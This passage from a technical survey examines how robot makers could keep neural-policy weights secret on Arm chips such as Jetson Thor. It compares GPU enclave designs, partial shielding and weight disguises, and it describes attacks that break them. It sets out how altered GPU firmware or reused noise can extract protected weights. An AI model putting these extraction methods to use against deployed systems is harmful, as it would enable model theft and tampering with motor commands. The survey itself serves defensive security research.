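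Some phones and televisions already let a GPU process data that the kernel can't read. Film studios require this before a streaming service may show their films in high quality. A trusted application in the secure world holds the film's key and decrypts the compressed film into a carve-out that Linux can't access. The video decoder writes the decoded frames to protected memory too, and the GPU can combine them with subtitles or menus before they go to the screen.

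Vulkan, a common programming interface for GPUs, has included optional support for protected memory since 2018. A protected GPU job can read ordinary and protected memory but can write only to protected memory, and the processor can't read the result. This rule resembles the H100's rule for its protected region, and it shows that such a rule can work on a chip whose GPU has no memory of its own.

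With a film, Linux can choose which program the GPU runs without learning much, because the pictures go to the screen and never have to return to Linux. A policy's commands, however, have to leave the enclave. If the enclave releases 400 two-byte numbers per control step and the kernel chooses the GPU program, the kernel could supply one that outputs 800 bytes of weights at each step instead of commands. At four steps per second, it would have all 6 GB of weights in about three weeks.

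A policy enclave must therefore control the GPU's programs as well as its memory, and check the programs before they run. Protected video systems also reserve memory for video frames rather than gigabytes of weights, and they don't normally give an outside developer an attestation report on the GPU. A robot maker could reuse the memory filters if the chip has them, but would have to add most of the other required features.

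### Thor against the list

Thor has some isolation on the processor side. According to NVIDIA's *Hafnium Secure Partition Manager*, secure-world partitions can share memory and exchange messages, so a maker could use one to guard keys or check commands. But the GPU driver runs in Linux. "Unconfirmed" in the table means NVIDIA may have the feature, but the documentation discussed so far doesn't establish it.

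| Requirement | Attack it stops | What is documented for Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory closed to ordinary software and other devices | The kernel maps the weights or has another device read them | Secure-world memory, 80 MB by default; access by the GPU unconfirmed |
| Exclusive control of the GPU's command registers | The kernel tells the GPU to copy the weights out | No; the driver in Linux controls the GPU |
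| Page tables the kernel can't alter | The kernel redirects a layer's output | No; the kernel manages them |
| Verified GPU firmware | Altered firmware copies the weights | Secure boot for startup software; a check on GPU firmware unconfirmed |
| Clearing between jobs | The next program reads leftover activations | Not outside the kernel's control |
| Protected path for images and commands | The kernel reads or replaces them | Unconfirmed; Linux normally handles both |
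| Attestation of processor and GPU together | A false or incomplete enclave receives the model | Apparently not, according to the reply about confidential computing on NVIDIA's forum |
| Keys released only after attestation | The attacker decrypts a copied model file | Keys tied to the chip, but no release based on a report about the GPU |
| Memory encryption with integrity | Someone taps or alters main memory | Encryption on by default; integrity protection unconfirmed |

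## Enclaves built on Arm chips, and the attack through GPU firmware

Jetson Thor lacks most of what a GPU enclave needs, but researchers have built much of it on other Arm chips, usually without changing the hardware. Their designs differ mainly in how much software they add to the trusted computing base. Some leave the GPU driver in Linux and guard its work with a little over a thousand lines of code, while others run the driver inside the enclave. A later attack called MOLE bypassed the smaller designs through a processor inside the GPU, because the untrusted kernel loaded that processor's firmware.

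### StrongBox: guarding a driver that stays in Linux

The size and weaknesses of GPU drivers are good reasons to keep them out of an enclave. Arm's driver for one generation of Mali GPUs has about 30,000 lines of code, and PhantomMap, an attack by Hu and colleagues, exploits weaknesses in such drivers. SecDeep, an earlier design, moved the driver into TrustZone's secure world. *StrongBox*, by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), instead leaves the driver in Linux and adds its own code to the secure monitor, the most privileged firmware on an Arm chip.

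A protected GPU job then runs like this:

1. The Linux driver reserves memory for the job in a fixed region, writes the GPU's page tables and loads the data, which is still encrypted.
2. The driver holds back other GPU work, waits until the GPU is idle and passes the job to the monitor.
3. The monitor cuts Linux off from the GPU's command registers and checks that no hidden job is running.
4. The monitor closes the job's memory to Linux and to other devices, and checks the page tables for entries that would send data elsewhere.
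5. The monitor decrypts the data, compares the data and the GPU program with their expected fingerprints, and starts the job.
6. When the GPU signals that it has finished, the monitor encrypts the results, reopens the memory and gives Linux its access to the registers back.

The monitor blocks Linux's access to protected memory with a second set of page tables underneath the kernel's own, as a hypervisor would. It blocks other devices with TrustZone's memory filter. That filter can handle only eight regions, too few for the scattered buffers of a GPU job, so the page tables handle the finer-grained protection. The monitor gives the processor back to other programs while the GPU computes. Those programs ran 1.91% slower on average during a protected job, compared with 1.28% during an ordinary one.

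Encrypting everything after every job would be far too slow. One test program, which solves a system of equations, splits its work into 4,094 GPU jobs and normally takes 49 seconds. With encryption around every job, it took almost 37 minutes. Deng and colleagues therefore let developers mark data that a later job will need, and the monitor leaves that data unencrypted in closed memory. This cut the program's time to 52 seconds. In a neural network, activations can stay in closed memory from one layer to the next, and the monitor encrypts only the final output.

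Deng and colleagues tested StrongBox on a Juno R2, an Arm development board with a Mali-T624 GPU and 8 GB of memory. Six general-purpose GPU programs ran between 4.70% and 15.26% slower. Three image-recognition networks ran 2.80%, 8.48% and 19.67% slower, and the last figure is for MobileNet-v1, the largest of the three. In the network tests, the monitor checked the weights for changes but did not keep them secret. They arrived unencrypted, so a hostile kernel could have copied them before the job started. StrongBox can also decrypt weights, but these figures don't include the time that takes.

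The StrongBox paper reports 1,366 lines of trusted code, but its breakdown adds up to 1,773, with 568 listed under the Linux driver and 1,205 under the monitor. Both totals are small, but they count only the code StrongBox adds. *CAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the existing monitor firmware at about 400,000 lines and OP-TEE at about 300,000. Deng and colleagues trust all of that code, along with the GPU and its firmware, and exclude physical and side-channel attacks.

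### CAGE: an empty job for Linux, the real data in a realm

CAGE builds on Arm's CCA and keeps the data in a realm. The GPU driver in Linux has to prepare each job without ever accessing its data, so Wang and colleagues give the driver a stub, a job with the right structure but no confidential data in its buffers. The driver reserves memory for the stub, builds its page tables and puts it in the queue like any other job.

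When the stub's turn comes, the monitor builds the real job inside the realm. It copies the driver's page-table entries after checking them, but points the data entries at the realm's buffers. It then locks the GPU's registers, checks the GPU program against a signature the developer supplied, and starts the job. The results stay in the realm. Because the confidential data never passes through Linux's memory, the monitor doesn't need to encrypt and decrypt it for each job.

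CCA normally treats a GPU without device assignment as an ordinary device, which can't access realm memory. Wang and colleagues give the GPU its own table of which memory belongs to which world. This table marks the current realm's memory as normal so the GPU can access it, while the tables for the processor and other devices keep that memory closed. Each realm has a separate GPU table, so a job from one realm can't read another's data.

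CAGE adds 1,301 lines of code to the monitor, and the code that separates realms on the processor takes another 2,000 to 26,000. CAGE slowed the same six GPU programs by 0.58% to 5.31%, averaging 2.45%. The three networks slowed by 1.24% to 7.64%, this time with the weights kept secret. CAGE is also less restrictive than StrongBox because it works alongside a hypervisor and can let another realm use the GPU after each job instead of after a whole program.

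These results come from two partial prototypes, because no chip with CCA was available. Wang and colleagues tested the protections on Arm's simulator, which had no suitable GPU, so a test device made the memory requests instead. They measured speed on the Juno board, replacing CCA's instructions with older ones that they expected to take about as long. The board couldn't reproduce the memory check, and they say real hardware may be slightly slower.

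### ASGARD: the driver moves into a virtual machine

Both of those designs need changes to the secure monitor, which the chip maker supplies and often keeps closed. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work on existing chips without such changes. It runs the driver, the accelerator's other software and the model inside a protected virtual machine, and a small hypervisor beneath Linux keeps the kernel out of that machine.

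The prototype runs on the Rockchip RK3588S and protects its NPU (neural processing unit, a circuit built only for neural networks). When the device starts, the hypervisor takes control of the address-translation units and the NPU's reset before Linux can access either. The virtual machine then proves its identity to the developer's server and receives the model. When the virtual machine requests the NPU, the hypervisor gives it access to the NPU's registers and restricts the NPU to that virtual machine's memory. Before anything else can use the NPU, the hypervisor resets it and clears the data the model left behind.

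Linux still manages the device's resources and can take the NPU back at any time, though the hypervisor wipes the memory first. If an intruder took the NPU back while the robot was moving, a separate controller would have to bring the robot to a safe stop.

A virtual machine adds far more code to the trusted part than StrongBox or CAGE does, because it contains an operating system as well as the driver. Moon and colleagues cut the image to 17.4 MB by removing everything the model didn't need. An ordinary Linux program can't directly call the driver inside the virtual machine, so a driver flaw is harder to exploit there than in PhantomMap, where the attacker's own program uses the driver.

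Most of the slowdown came from the NPU interrupting the processor whenever it reached an unsupported operation. Each interruption forced a switch out of the protected virtual machine and back. Moon and colleagues rearranged the models to group these operations together. In the best case, an object-detection network called SSD-MobileNetV1, switches fell from 13 to 2 and the protected model ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected one. That speedup reflects the rearrangement more than the enclave's overhead, and other models may do worse.

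ASGARD returns only the model's final label to Linux and withholds the confidence scores because they would help someone copy the model. A robot policy can't withhold information this way, because the motors need every number in its commands. ASGARD protects only against software attacks and assumes the secure world is trustworthy.

Another approach, used in the 2024 design sNPU, is to separate trusted and untrusted work in the NPU's own circuits. This can protect data that never leaves the NPU, which filters on main memory can't do. But these circuits have to be part of the chip from the start, so the approach can't help robots already in use.

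| | StrongBox | CAGE | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the trusted part | Code in the monitor | Code in the monitor, and a realm for the data | Hypervisor code, and a virtual machine with the driver |
| Size of the addition | 1,366 lines | 1,301 lines, plus the software that separates realms | 17.4 MB virtual machine image, plus hypervisor changes |
| Tested on | Mali-T624 GPU | Simulator; Mali-T624 GPU for speed | Rockchip NPU |
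| Effect on running time of networks | 2.80% to 19.67% longer | 1.24% to 7.64% longer | 1.36% shorter in the best case |
| Weights kept secret in those tests | No | Yes | Yes |

### A 40-millisecond policy with a 50-millisecond deadline

Suppose a policy takes 40 milliseconds to compute and the robot needs its commands within 50. StrongBox's overheads on the six general programs would raise the time to between 41.9 and 46.1 milliseconds, and the 19.67% overhead on MobileNet-v1 would raise it to 47.9. CAGE's worst overhead, 7.64%, would raise it to 43.1, so the policy would still meet its deadline in every case.

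Holding the GPU exclusively for a protected job might delay other work on the robot. If the policy runs every 50 milliseconds and holds the GPU for 46.1, mapping and object detection share the remaining 3.9 milliseconds, down from 10. The driver also waits for the GPU to become idle before it starts a protected job. If an object-detection job is already running and takes another 5 milliseconds, the policy finishes after 51.1 milliseconds and misses its deadline. Deng and colleagues argue that exclusive use does little harm because protected jobs are short. Their example is face recognition on a phone, which takes under a second, but a robot that runs its policy every 50 milliseconds has less time to spare.

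The percentages may also be misleading, because part of the added time depends on the number of jobs rather than their length. StrongBox added 175 milliseconds to MobileNet-v1, of which 144 went on protecting the data. The remaining 31 went mostly on scheduling and on switching in and out of protected mode. Wang and colleagues ran the same network as 47 GPU jobs. If StrongBox used the same number, those 31 milliseconds come to about 0.7 per job, regardless of how much each job computed.

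At that rate, a policy that also needed 47 jobs would take 40 + 31 = 71 milliseconds, well past its deadline. A robot chip should switch faster than the Juno board's old, slow processor, and software can combine several small jobs into one. But a robot chip's GPU is also faster, which shortens each job and makes a fixed delay per job a larger share of the total time. The added time per job is therefore a more useful measurement for a robot maker than the percentage.

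CAGE's smallest network, LeNet-5, which recognises handwritten digits, took 337 milliseconds in total, but the GPU computed for only 1.3 of them. Nearly all the rest went on ordinary GPU software in Linux, probably to set up the program. CAGE's protection took 1.5 milliseconds, which is about 0.4% of the total but more than the GPU's own computing time. A robot sets up its policy once and then runs it thousands of times, so the overhead should be measured against GPU time alone. By that measure, CAGE's protection added 14% on MobileNet-v1, which would turn 40 milliseconds into 45.7. Some of that protection work may also be needed only once, in which case the figure would be lower.

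The example policy is also about 370 times as large as the model in the StrongBox test, with 6 GB of weights compared with MobileNet-v1's 16 MB. Checking the 16 MB took 101 milliseconds. At the same speed, checking 6 GB would take 37 seconds, which is acceptable when the robot starts but impossible at every control step. The enclave would therefore have to keep the weights in closed memory for as long as the robot runs. This would take more than 20 times the 256 MB that StrongBox's prototype reserves for protected jobs.

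The Mali GPUs and software of that time already ran jobs one after another, so StrongBox lost little performance by requiring it. Running jobs one at a time would slow Thor more, and tests on a Mali-T624 don't show how much.

### MOLE: the processor inside the GPU

StrongBox and CAGE both depend on the GPU doing only what its registers and page tables specify, and MOLE attacked that assumption.

Some Mali GPUs contain a microcontroller, a small processor that schedules jobs and allocates the GPU's resources. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined GPUs on which the Linux kernel supplied the microcontroller's firmware. Deng and Zhang, two members of the MOLE team, had worked on StrongBox.

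The researchers tested whether the controller would accept altered firmware and what that firmware could reach. They changed the firmware to write a marker value to ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The marker appeared, so nothing had checked the firmware. They then had it write to memory that the enclave had closed off, and the marker appeared there too.

The second result follows from how these enclaves work. The memory filter has to let the GPU reach the closed memory, or the GPU couldn't run the job. The controller is part of the GPU, so the filter lets its requests through too. The controller has its own memory protection, but the kernel or the firmware can turn that protection off.

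An intruder could attack a protected policy by taking over the kernel and loading altered firmware when the GPU starts. Linux then submits a protected job, and the monitor locks the registers, checks the page tables and decrypts the data. The checks all succeed because the intruder hasn't changed anything they cover. The controller receives a signal whenever a job is submitted or completed, so the altered firmware can detect when the data is ready and read it from the closed memory.

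*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), a proposal for stopping the attack, reports that it reads data at more than 40 MB per second. At 40 MB per second, copying the example policy's 6 GB of weights would take two and a half minutes. Activations would be harder to collect in full, because copying one layer's 3 MiB tensor would take about 79 milliseconds and the GPU would probably overwrite it before the copy finished. The firmware could still sample them. It could also change the results, which on a robot means changing the motor commands while the enclave appears to be working normally.

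Deng and colleagues had said that they trusted the GPU's firmware because secure boot and attestation could guarantee it. But secure boot checks the software that starts the device, and the GPU driver loads the GPU's firmware file later, from an ordinary Linux folder. Unless something checks that file, a robot can pass every secure-boot check and still run altered GPU firmware.

### Which designs MOLE defeats

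Lu and colleagues target what they call shim-style enclaves, which put a thin layer of trusted code around an untrusted driver, naming StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE. StrongBox and CAGE were tested on the Mali-T624, an older GPU that takes its jobs through registers and may lack a controller the attack could use. Even if the attack fails on that GPU, the designs would still be vulnerable because they are meant to work on newer Mali GPUs too.

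CAGE limits the damage somewhat. While a protected job runs, CAGE's table lets the GPU reach only the current realm, the job's description and its program, so altered firmware couldn't read other realms or write directly to ordinary memory. But it could presumably hide data in the job's description, which Linux gets back afterwards, or keep it inside the controller until the job ends.

NVIDIA's H100 checks firmware signatures, which stops a hostile kernel from loading its own firmware. Lu and colleagues group the H100 with ACAI, a design that brings accelerators into CCA realms, because both keep the driver inside a protected virtual machine. But moving the driver into a realm helps only if the accelerator also rejects firmware that an attacker loaded before the realm took control.

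ASGARD addresses that problem by having the hypervisor reset the NPU and reload authentic firmware each time control of the NPU changes, so altered firmware should be gone before the protected virtual machine gets access. This depends on the reset clearing everything, which Moon and colleagues say designers have to check for each accelerator. MOLE demonstrates its attack on Mali GPUs, not on Rockchip's NPU.

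### Checking the firmware, and what that adds to the trusted code

To prevent this attack, FAARM has the secure monitor verify the firmware before the GPU runs it. The GPU's maker signs each firmware file together with its version number. When Linux tries to load a file, the monitor checks the signature and rejects any version that isn't newer than the last one it accepted. It then copies the firmware to the GPU and locks it against changes, so Linux can't swap the file after the check.

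In tests, this took an average of 1.56 milliseconds, including 1.34 to check the signature. The monitor would do it when the GPU starts, so it wouldn't slow down individual control steps.

FAARM hasn't run on a Mali GPU. Hasan simulated the monitor, the Linux driver and the attacks in Google Colab, an online programming service. The simulation shows that the checking procedure rejects altered and outdated files, as a correctly written signature check should. It can't show whether the monitor can write to the controller's memory and lock it on a real chip, which is harder. Hasan says that the design still needs tests on hardware, and that if a chip can't lock the firmware, software alone can't fully prevent changes during a power cycle.

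The version rule would also need to change in a product. As written, it rejects the version already accepted, so a robot that loads the same firmware after each restart would fail the check the second time it loads it. The monitor should accept the current version and reject only older ones.

Lu and colleagues raise a different objection, about code size. They estimate that the firmware and the code around it come to about 60,000 lines, compared with about 5,000 for a shim-style enclave. Verifying the firmware inside the enclave would therefore make the trusted code about 13 times as large and remove most of the reason for building a thin enclave.

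This objection is only partly right. The firmware can read everything the enclave protects, so it was always part of the trusted computing base, even if nobody counted it. Counting it makes the design look worse but not less secure. The objection is stronger against new code in the monitor, since a flaw there would expose the whole device. The monitor needs little extra code if it only checks a signature and copies a file, but much more if it has to parse the firmware's format and manage the controller.

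Someone also has to decide which firmware is genuine. Lu and colleagues describe a supply chain in which Arm gives closed-source firmware to chip makers under confidentiality agreements, and they pass it on to developers. Some post the files on GitHub, where an attacker could offer a convincing fake. A robot maker can't inspect the firmware it receives. It could sign the version it has tested, but the signature would prove only that the robot runs the same file, not that the file is safe.

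### Carrying these designs over to a Jetson

NVIDIA's GPUs contain similar small processors. Lu and colleagues list a system processor that schedules work and a security processor that handles confidential computing and verifies firmware, and note that NVIDIA has published few details about either. They say that AMD doesn't allow modified firmware on the scheduler in its GPUs. This doesn't establish whether Jetson's integrated GPU checks its firmware in a way the kernel can't bypass, so a developer planning an enclave there would first have to get that answer from NVIDIA.

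Adapting StrongBox to a Jetson would take detailed knowledge of the GPU. Even on a Mali, whose kernel driver is open source, Deng and colleagues had to reverse-engineer where a job's program begins and use an unofficial description of the GPU's instructions to find where the program ends. The monitor needs both locations to check that it is about to start the right program. NVIDIA could build such a check much more easily than an outside team.

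CAGE needs CCA, which NVIDIA doesn't offer on Jetson as far as the public evidence shows. It also needs separate memory tables for the GPU and other devices. Wang and colleagues found that on several chips, one address-translation unit serves many devices. One is NVIDIA's Tegra X1, an older relative of the chips in today's Jetson modules. CCA currently gives each unit a single table, so on such a chip, giving the GPU access to a realm would also give access to the other devices that share the unit, including any that the kernel controls.

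ASGARD's approach needs no new processor features and is probably the closest fit for chips already on sale. The hypervisor would need to control the GPU's access to memory and be able to reset the GPU in a way that clears its memory and restores genuine firmware. NVIDIA's driver would also have to work inside the protected virtual machine. Sharing the GPU would be harder than in Moon and colleagues' prototype, whose accelerator runs only neural networks. If other programs on a Jetson stayed outside the virtual machine, each reset and handover of the GPU would take time from the control step.

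## Third view: shield only part of the model

A full GPU enclave needs hardware or low-level software that a robot maker usually can't add to a chip it has bought. Partial shielding uses the small, slow enclave the chip already has. The enclave holds only an essential part of the model, and the unprotected GPU does the heavy arithmetic, often on disguised data. Someone who copies everything in GPU memory should still lack a working policy.

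*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network inside a processor enclave can slow it down by about 50 times. Most of that work is multiplication. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, in language models, multiplying by weights takes about 66% of the operations and the products inside attention take about 25%. An enclave that handles only the remaining steps therefore does less than a tenth of the operations.

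Some designs put chosen layers or adapters (small add-on networks) in the enclave and run the rest unprotected. Others send nearly all the large multiplications to the GPU but mask the activations, disguise the weights, or both.

### Choosing which layers to hide

Early proposals mostly tried to fit a network into very little memory. In *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019), VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues had roughly 7 MB for a trusted application in OP-TEE, while even MobileNet-v2, a network for phones, needed 630 MB. They suggested loading and decrypting one layer at a time, or splitting large layers further. They also considered running the early layers in the normal world and only the later ones in the enclave.

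Later designs gave the open part to the GPU and disagreed about which part to hide. Zhang and colleagues tested one design of each kind, with these settings:

| Design | What the enclave held |
|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer |
| Serdab | The first four layers |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights |
| Soter | A random 20% of the layers; the others multiplied by a secret number |
| ShadowNet | The nonlinear functions; the other layers' weights disguised |

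The attacker started from a public model similar to the victim, added what the exposed weights revealed, and trained the result on the victim's answers to a limited number of queries. The copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made by an attacker who saw only the answers. Without any protection, they were 4.24 times as accurate, so the enclaves provided very little protection.

Zhang and colleagues blame the order in which developers work. A developer usually trains all of a public model on private data and then decides what to hide. By then, the training may have changed weights throughout the network. Hiding more layers helps, but the right number varied so much between models and datasets that a developer would have to find it by experiment each time.

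Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order. The developer keeps the public model unchanged, attaches small private slices to it and trains only those. The slices run in the enclave, and the public part runs on the GPU. In their tests, a model protected by TEESlice was about as hard to copy as one run entirely inside an enclave, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier partial designs and no loss of accuracy.

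This could suit a policy built on a public vision-language model, but the developer has to plan for it before training. It is less useful to a company whose base model is also secret. The tests assumed that the model returns only a label, which a robot policy can't do.

### Masking the activations

If the numbers entering and leaving a slice inside the enclave are exposed on the GPU, an attacker with enough input-output pairs can solve for the slice's weights. Masking hides these numbers. The enclave adds a list of random numbers r to the activations x and sends x + r to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by its weights W and returns W(x + r), which equals Wx + Wr, and the enclave subtracts Wr.

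Take a layer with weights W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]], activations x = (1, 2) and a mask r = (5, −1):

- The enclave sends x + r = (6, 1).
- The GPU returns (2 × 6 + 1 × 1, 0 × 6 + 3 × 1) = (13, 3).
- The enclave subtracts Wr = (2 × 5 − 1, −3) = (9, −3), which leaves Wx = (4, 6).

The GPU never receives x, but it needs W in plain numbers to do the multiplication. Masking therefore hides what the robot sees and leaves the weights open to anyone who can read GPU memory. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues list Slalom, which pioneered this method, among the designs that can't prevent model theft.

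If the mask r is an ordinary decimal, x + r reveals a little about x, since a very large sum suggests a large x. Careful designs convert the values to whole numbers and calculate modulo a large prime, so sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. If r is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to one less than the prime, so is x + r, whatever x is.

Calculating Wr takes as many multiplications as calculating Wx, so the enclave saves no work unless it has Wr ready in advance. The trick also works only for linear steps. Suppose a layer replaces negative values with zero, x is −2 and r is 5. The layer would leave both x + r = 3 and r = 5 unchanged, so subtracting them gives −2 instead of the correct 0. The activations therefore have to return to the enclave before every nonlinear function.

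This happens four times in a typical layer of a language or vision-language model: once around the multiplications that prepare attention, once around the one that follows it, and once around each of the two in the feed-forward part. If the example policy has 18 layers, like π0.5, that makes 72 round trips per control step.

### SecureInfer: the sensitive layers in Intel SGX

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its table of components puts the weight multiplications for attention and the feed-forward part inside the enclave, along with the products inside attention and the LoRA adapters, which are small corrections to a layer's weights that developers train instead of the whole layer. The GPU gets the embeddings, which turn words into numbers, as well as the activation functions and additions. Random masks protect values that pass between the enclave and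 the GPU.

The test model was a customised LLaMA-2 with only four layers, run on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4090. SecureInfer took 118 milliseconds to generate each new token, compared with 57 for the unprotected model on the GPU alone and 553 for the model entirely inside the enclave. It therefore took 2.06 times as long as the unprotected model. By these figures it was 4.7 times as fast as the full enclave, although the paper's conclusion gives 3.7.

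SecureInfer uses Intel SGX, an enclave built into some Intel processors, and the Arm chips in Jetson robots don't have it. A port to TrustZone would have to rebuild the part that runs in the enclave. Fitting that part into the much smaller memory of TrustZone's secure world would be hard, because SecureInfer does most of its weight multiplications inside the enclave.

The security test provides little evidence about an attacker who controls the kernel, because Nayan and colleagues trained copies on the model's answers alone. In one undefended test, a copy of LLaMA-2 matched 82.6% of the original's tokens. With the defences on, a copy matched 56.4%. The drop is probably due to a defence that slightly randomises the answers, since neither an open GPU nor an enclave makes any difference to an attacker who never reads memory. A robot could randomise its motor commands too, but this would make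 them less precise.

It is also unclear where the nonlinear layers run. The abstract lists them among the parts inside the enclave, but the table puts the activation functions on the GPU. If the activation functions run there, the GPU has to receive their inputs unmasked, for the reason given above. An attacker could then record the inputs and outputs of some of the hidden multiplications and try to solve for the weights.

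### Disguising the weights

To use the GPU for secret weights, the enclave has to change W in a way that it can undo in the result with little computation. The examples of common methods use the same small layer, and the correct answer is still (4, 6).

Permutation shuffles the rows. The GPU gets [[0, 3], [2, 1]] and returns (6, 4), and the enclave swaps the two numbers back. Scaling multiplies each row by a secret number. If that number is 2 for the first row, the GPU gets (4, 2) and returns 8, which the enclave halves.

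Added noise hides the values. A fully random table of noise R would be secure, but the enclave would have to calculate Rx to subtract it, which takes as much work as calculating Wx. Designers therefore use noise with a simple structure, such as a table in which every row is a multiple of one list. With the list v = (3, 1) and the multipliers u = (1, 2), the noise is [[3, 1], [6, 2]] and the GPU gets [[5, 2], [6, 5]]. It returns (9, 16). The enclave calculates 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 once, multiplies it by u to get (5, 10), and subtracts that from the GPU's result. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, the enclave does 4,096 multiplications instead of about 4.2 million.

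That structure is a "rank-one" mask, and adding several together gives a mask of higher rank. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses such low-rank masks to cover every weight. *LoRO* reports that the model took 1.49 times as long to run on average, compared with 112 times as long inside the enclave.

### Matching the disguise to a public model

Permutation and scaling have a weakness because they don't change the direction of each row of weights. If a row is pictured as an arrow, scaling changes only its length and permutation changes only its place in the list. Fine-tuning a public model on private data barely turns the arrows either, so an attacker can match each disguised arrow to the one in the public model that points in nearly the same direction.

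Wang, Dong and colleagues built this attack, ArrowMatch. After pairing the arrows, it adjusts their lengths by training on a small amount of data. Against the lightweight schemes tested, its copies were 1.67 times as accurate as those of an attacker who saw only answers, compared with 1.70 times when there was no protection. They then proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret arrow to every row before shuffling, so that the directions change too.

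ArrowCloak was broken after about a year. The secret arrow is the same for the whole table, so it leaves a pattern that is visible only across multiple rows. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, from August 2026, describes an attack that finds the secret arrow's direction with a standard matrix calculation, removes it and pairs the remaining arrows with the public model. The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the pairs, without queries or training data. The rebuilt classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

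ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical argument for its security, based on Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Rewriting ArrowCloak to resemble that problem doesn't prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break. A proof based on Learning with Errors would have to show that breaking ArrowCloak would also solve Learning with Errors.

Adding secret arrows makes the attack less useful, but each one gives the enclave more work, and the total increase is large. In a test on BERT, a small language model, the rebuilt model's agreement with the original fell from 95.53% with 64 arrows to 48.05% with 512. Even with 512, the attack paired 99.98% of the rows correctly.

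In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the disguises in several leading designs to combinations of permutation, scaling, sparse noise (a few altered entries) and low-rank noise. Their attack, Collapse, produced accurate copies from every such combination they tested, including ArrowCloak, LoRO and a scheme called TSQP. Many designs change the disguise every few rounds so that an attacker can't build up data about one version. Collapse exploits these changes by lining up several disguises of the same weights and working out what the noise must have been.

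Zhou and colleagues added two disguises that mix rows and columns. With these, an attacker's copies were, on average, only as good as copies made from the model's answers alone. But the researchers tested the disguises only against the existing version of Collapse, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, and they don't claim that the new scheme would withstand an attack designed for it.

All of these attacks use a public model as a reference. They would not have one if the policy were trained from scratch, and might not if the policy had moved far from its public starting point. Neither kind of policy would help against a flaw in how the enclave generates its noise.

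### Why reused noise gives the secrets away

An enclave that masks activations needs Wr for every new r. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that for LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, calculating Wr inside the enclave took over 70 milliseconds per layer for each token. The shortcut is to store a few noise lists and their products with W, then mix them in random proportions each time. With ten stored lists, the time fell to 0.23 milliseconds, and the memory per layer fell from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB.

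The mixtures aren't random enough to hide the activations fully. In the two-number example, suppose the enclave stores only n = (5, −1) and uses a random multiple of it as the mask. An attacker who controls the GPU can send the enclave zeros in place of real activations. The enclave adds its mask and sends back, say, (10, −2). The attacker now knows that in every mask the first number plus five times the second is zero. When the real activations (1, 2) arrive with three times n added, the GPU receives (16, −1), and 16 + 5 × (−1) = 11. With seven times n added, it receives (36, −5), and the sum is again 11, because the mask cancels out and leaves 1 + 5 × 2.

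In LLaMA-3 8B, the masked list has 14,336 numbers, and the noise is built from ten stored lists, so it can affect only ten independent combinations of those numbers. The attacker removes these and keeps the rest. Saini and colleagues used this against a scheme modelled on TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and has the enclave shuffle the activations to match. They submitted a list with a single 1, cancelled the noise and saw where the 1 had gone. Repeating this for each position revealed the whole shuffle and, from it, the layer's weights.

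The attack, which required no public model, took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers. The reconstructed model scored exactly the same as the original on a set of maths problems. It generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave.

The second attack was on the integrity checks in Soter and TSQP. These designs add test inputs whose answers the enclave already knows, to catch a GPU that returns false results. Soter makes its test inputs by combining ten stored ones, so they too stay within a few dimensions. An attacker can watch two separate batches of traffic and find the dimensions they share, then use these to tell tests from real data, answer the tests correctly and falsify the rest. On a robot, the falsified results would end up in the motor commands.

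Both attacks ran on simulated versions of the protocols, and the second assumed that real activations are random and independent. A robot's activations repeat from one frame to the next, so two batches would have more in common than the test inputs, and the attacker would first have to separate out the rest. The first attack needs the enclave to accept inputs the attacker chooses. An enclave could watch for suspicious inputs, such as repeated lists of zeros, and limit the rate of queries or end the session. Saini and colleagues didn't analyse such defences, but they note that these defences could make the attacks harder to carry out without fixing the flaw in the protocol. They did test storing more noise lists and using a random selection of them each time, and neither stopped the attacks.

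Fresh noise would work. A trusted server could calculate Wr for masks that the enclave uses only once, but a robot would use them up very quickly. If each of the 72 multiplications produces 2,048 four-byte numbers for each of 768 tokens, one control step needs about 453 MB of precomputed results, or 6.5 TB an hour at four steps per second.

### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

The weights can also be left unencrypted but scattered in memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes data-centre software that shuffles the placement of layers and spreads the weights over the GPU's physical memory. It also shapes the traffic on the link to the processor so that a thief can capture less of it. The model's own program can still find the weights because its page tables record where each piece is, but someone who taps the link or dumps the memory from outside gets fragments in no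 useful order.

CloakLM uses no enclave, and its stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It trusts the operating system and drivers. Jain and colleagues say it doesn't defend against an attacker who has taken over the host's operating system or who can read the page tables. The privileged attacker on a robot is exactly this kind of attacker. An integrated GPU also has no link on which to shape traffic. Scattering might still hinder an ordinary program that picks up leftover fragments of another program's data, or someone who taps the memory chips of a robot without memory encryption.

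### Whether the transfers fit a control step

In SecureInfer's tests, moving one tensor from the GPU to the processor took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds, and moving it back took under 0.01. At that rate, 72 round trips add 14 to 22 milliseconds. A robot with a 250-millisecond cycle probably has time for this, but the policy from the previous section already takes 40 milliseconds and would miss its 50-millisecond deadline. Policies that compute a movement in several passes would repeat some of the trips on each pass.

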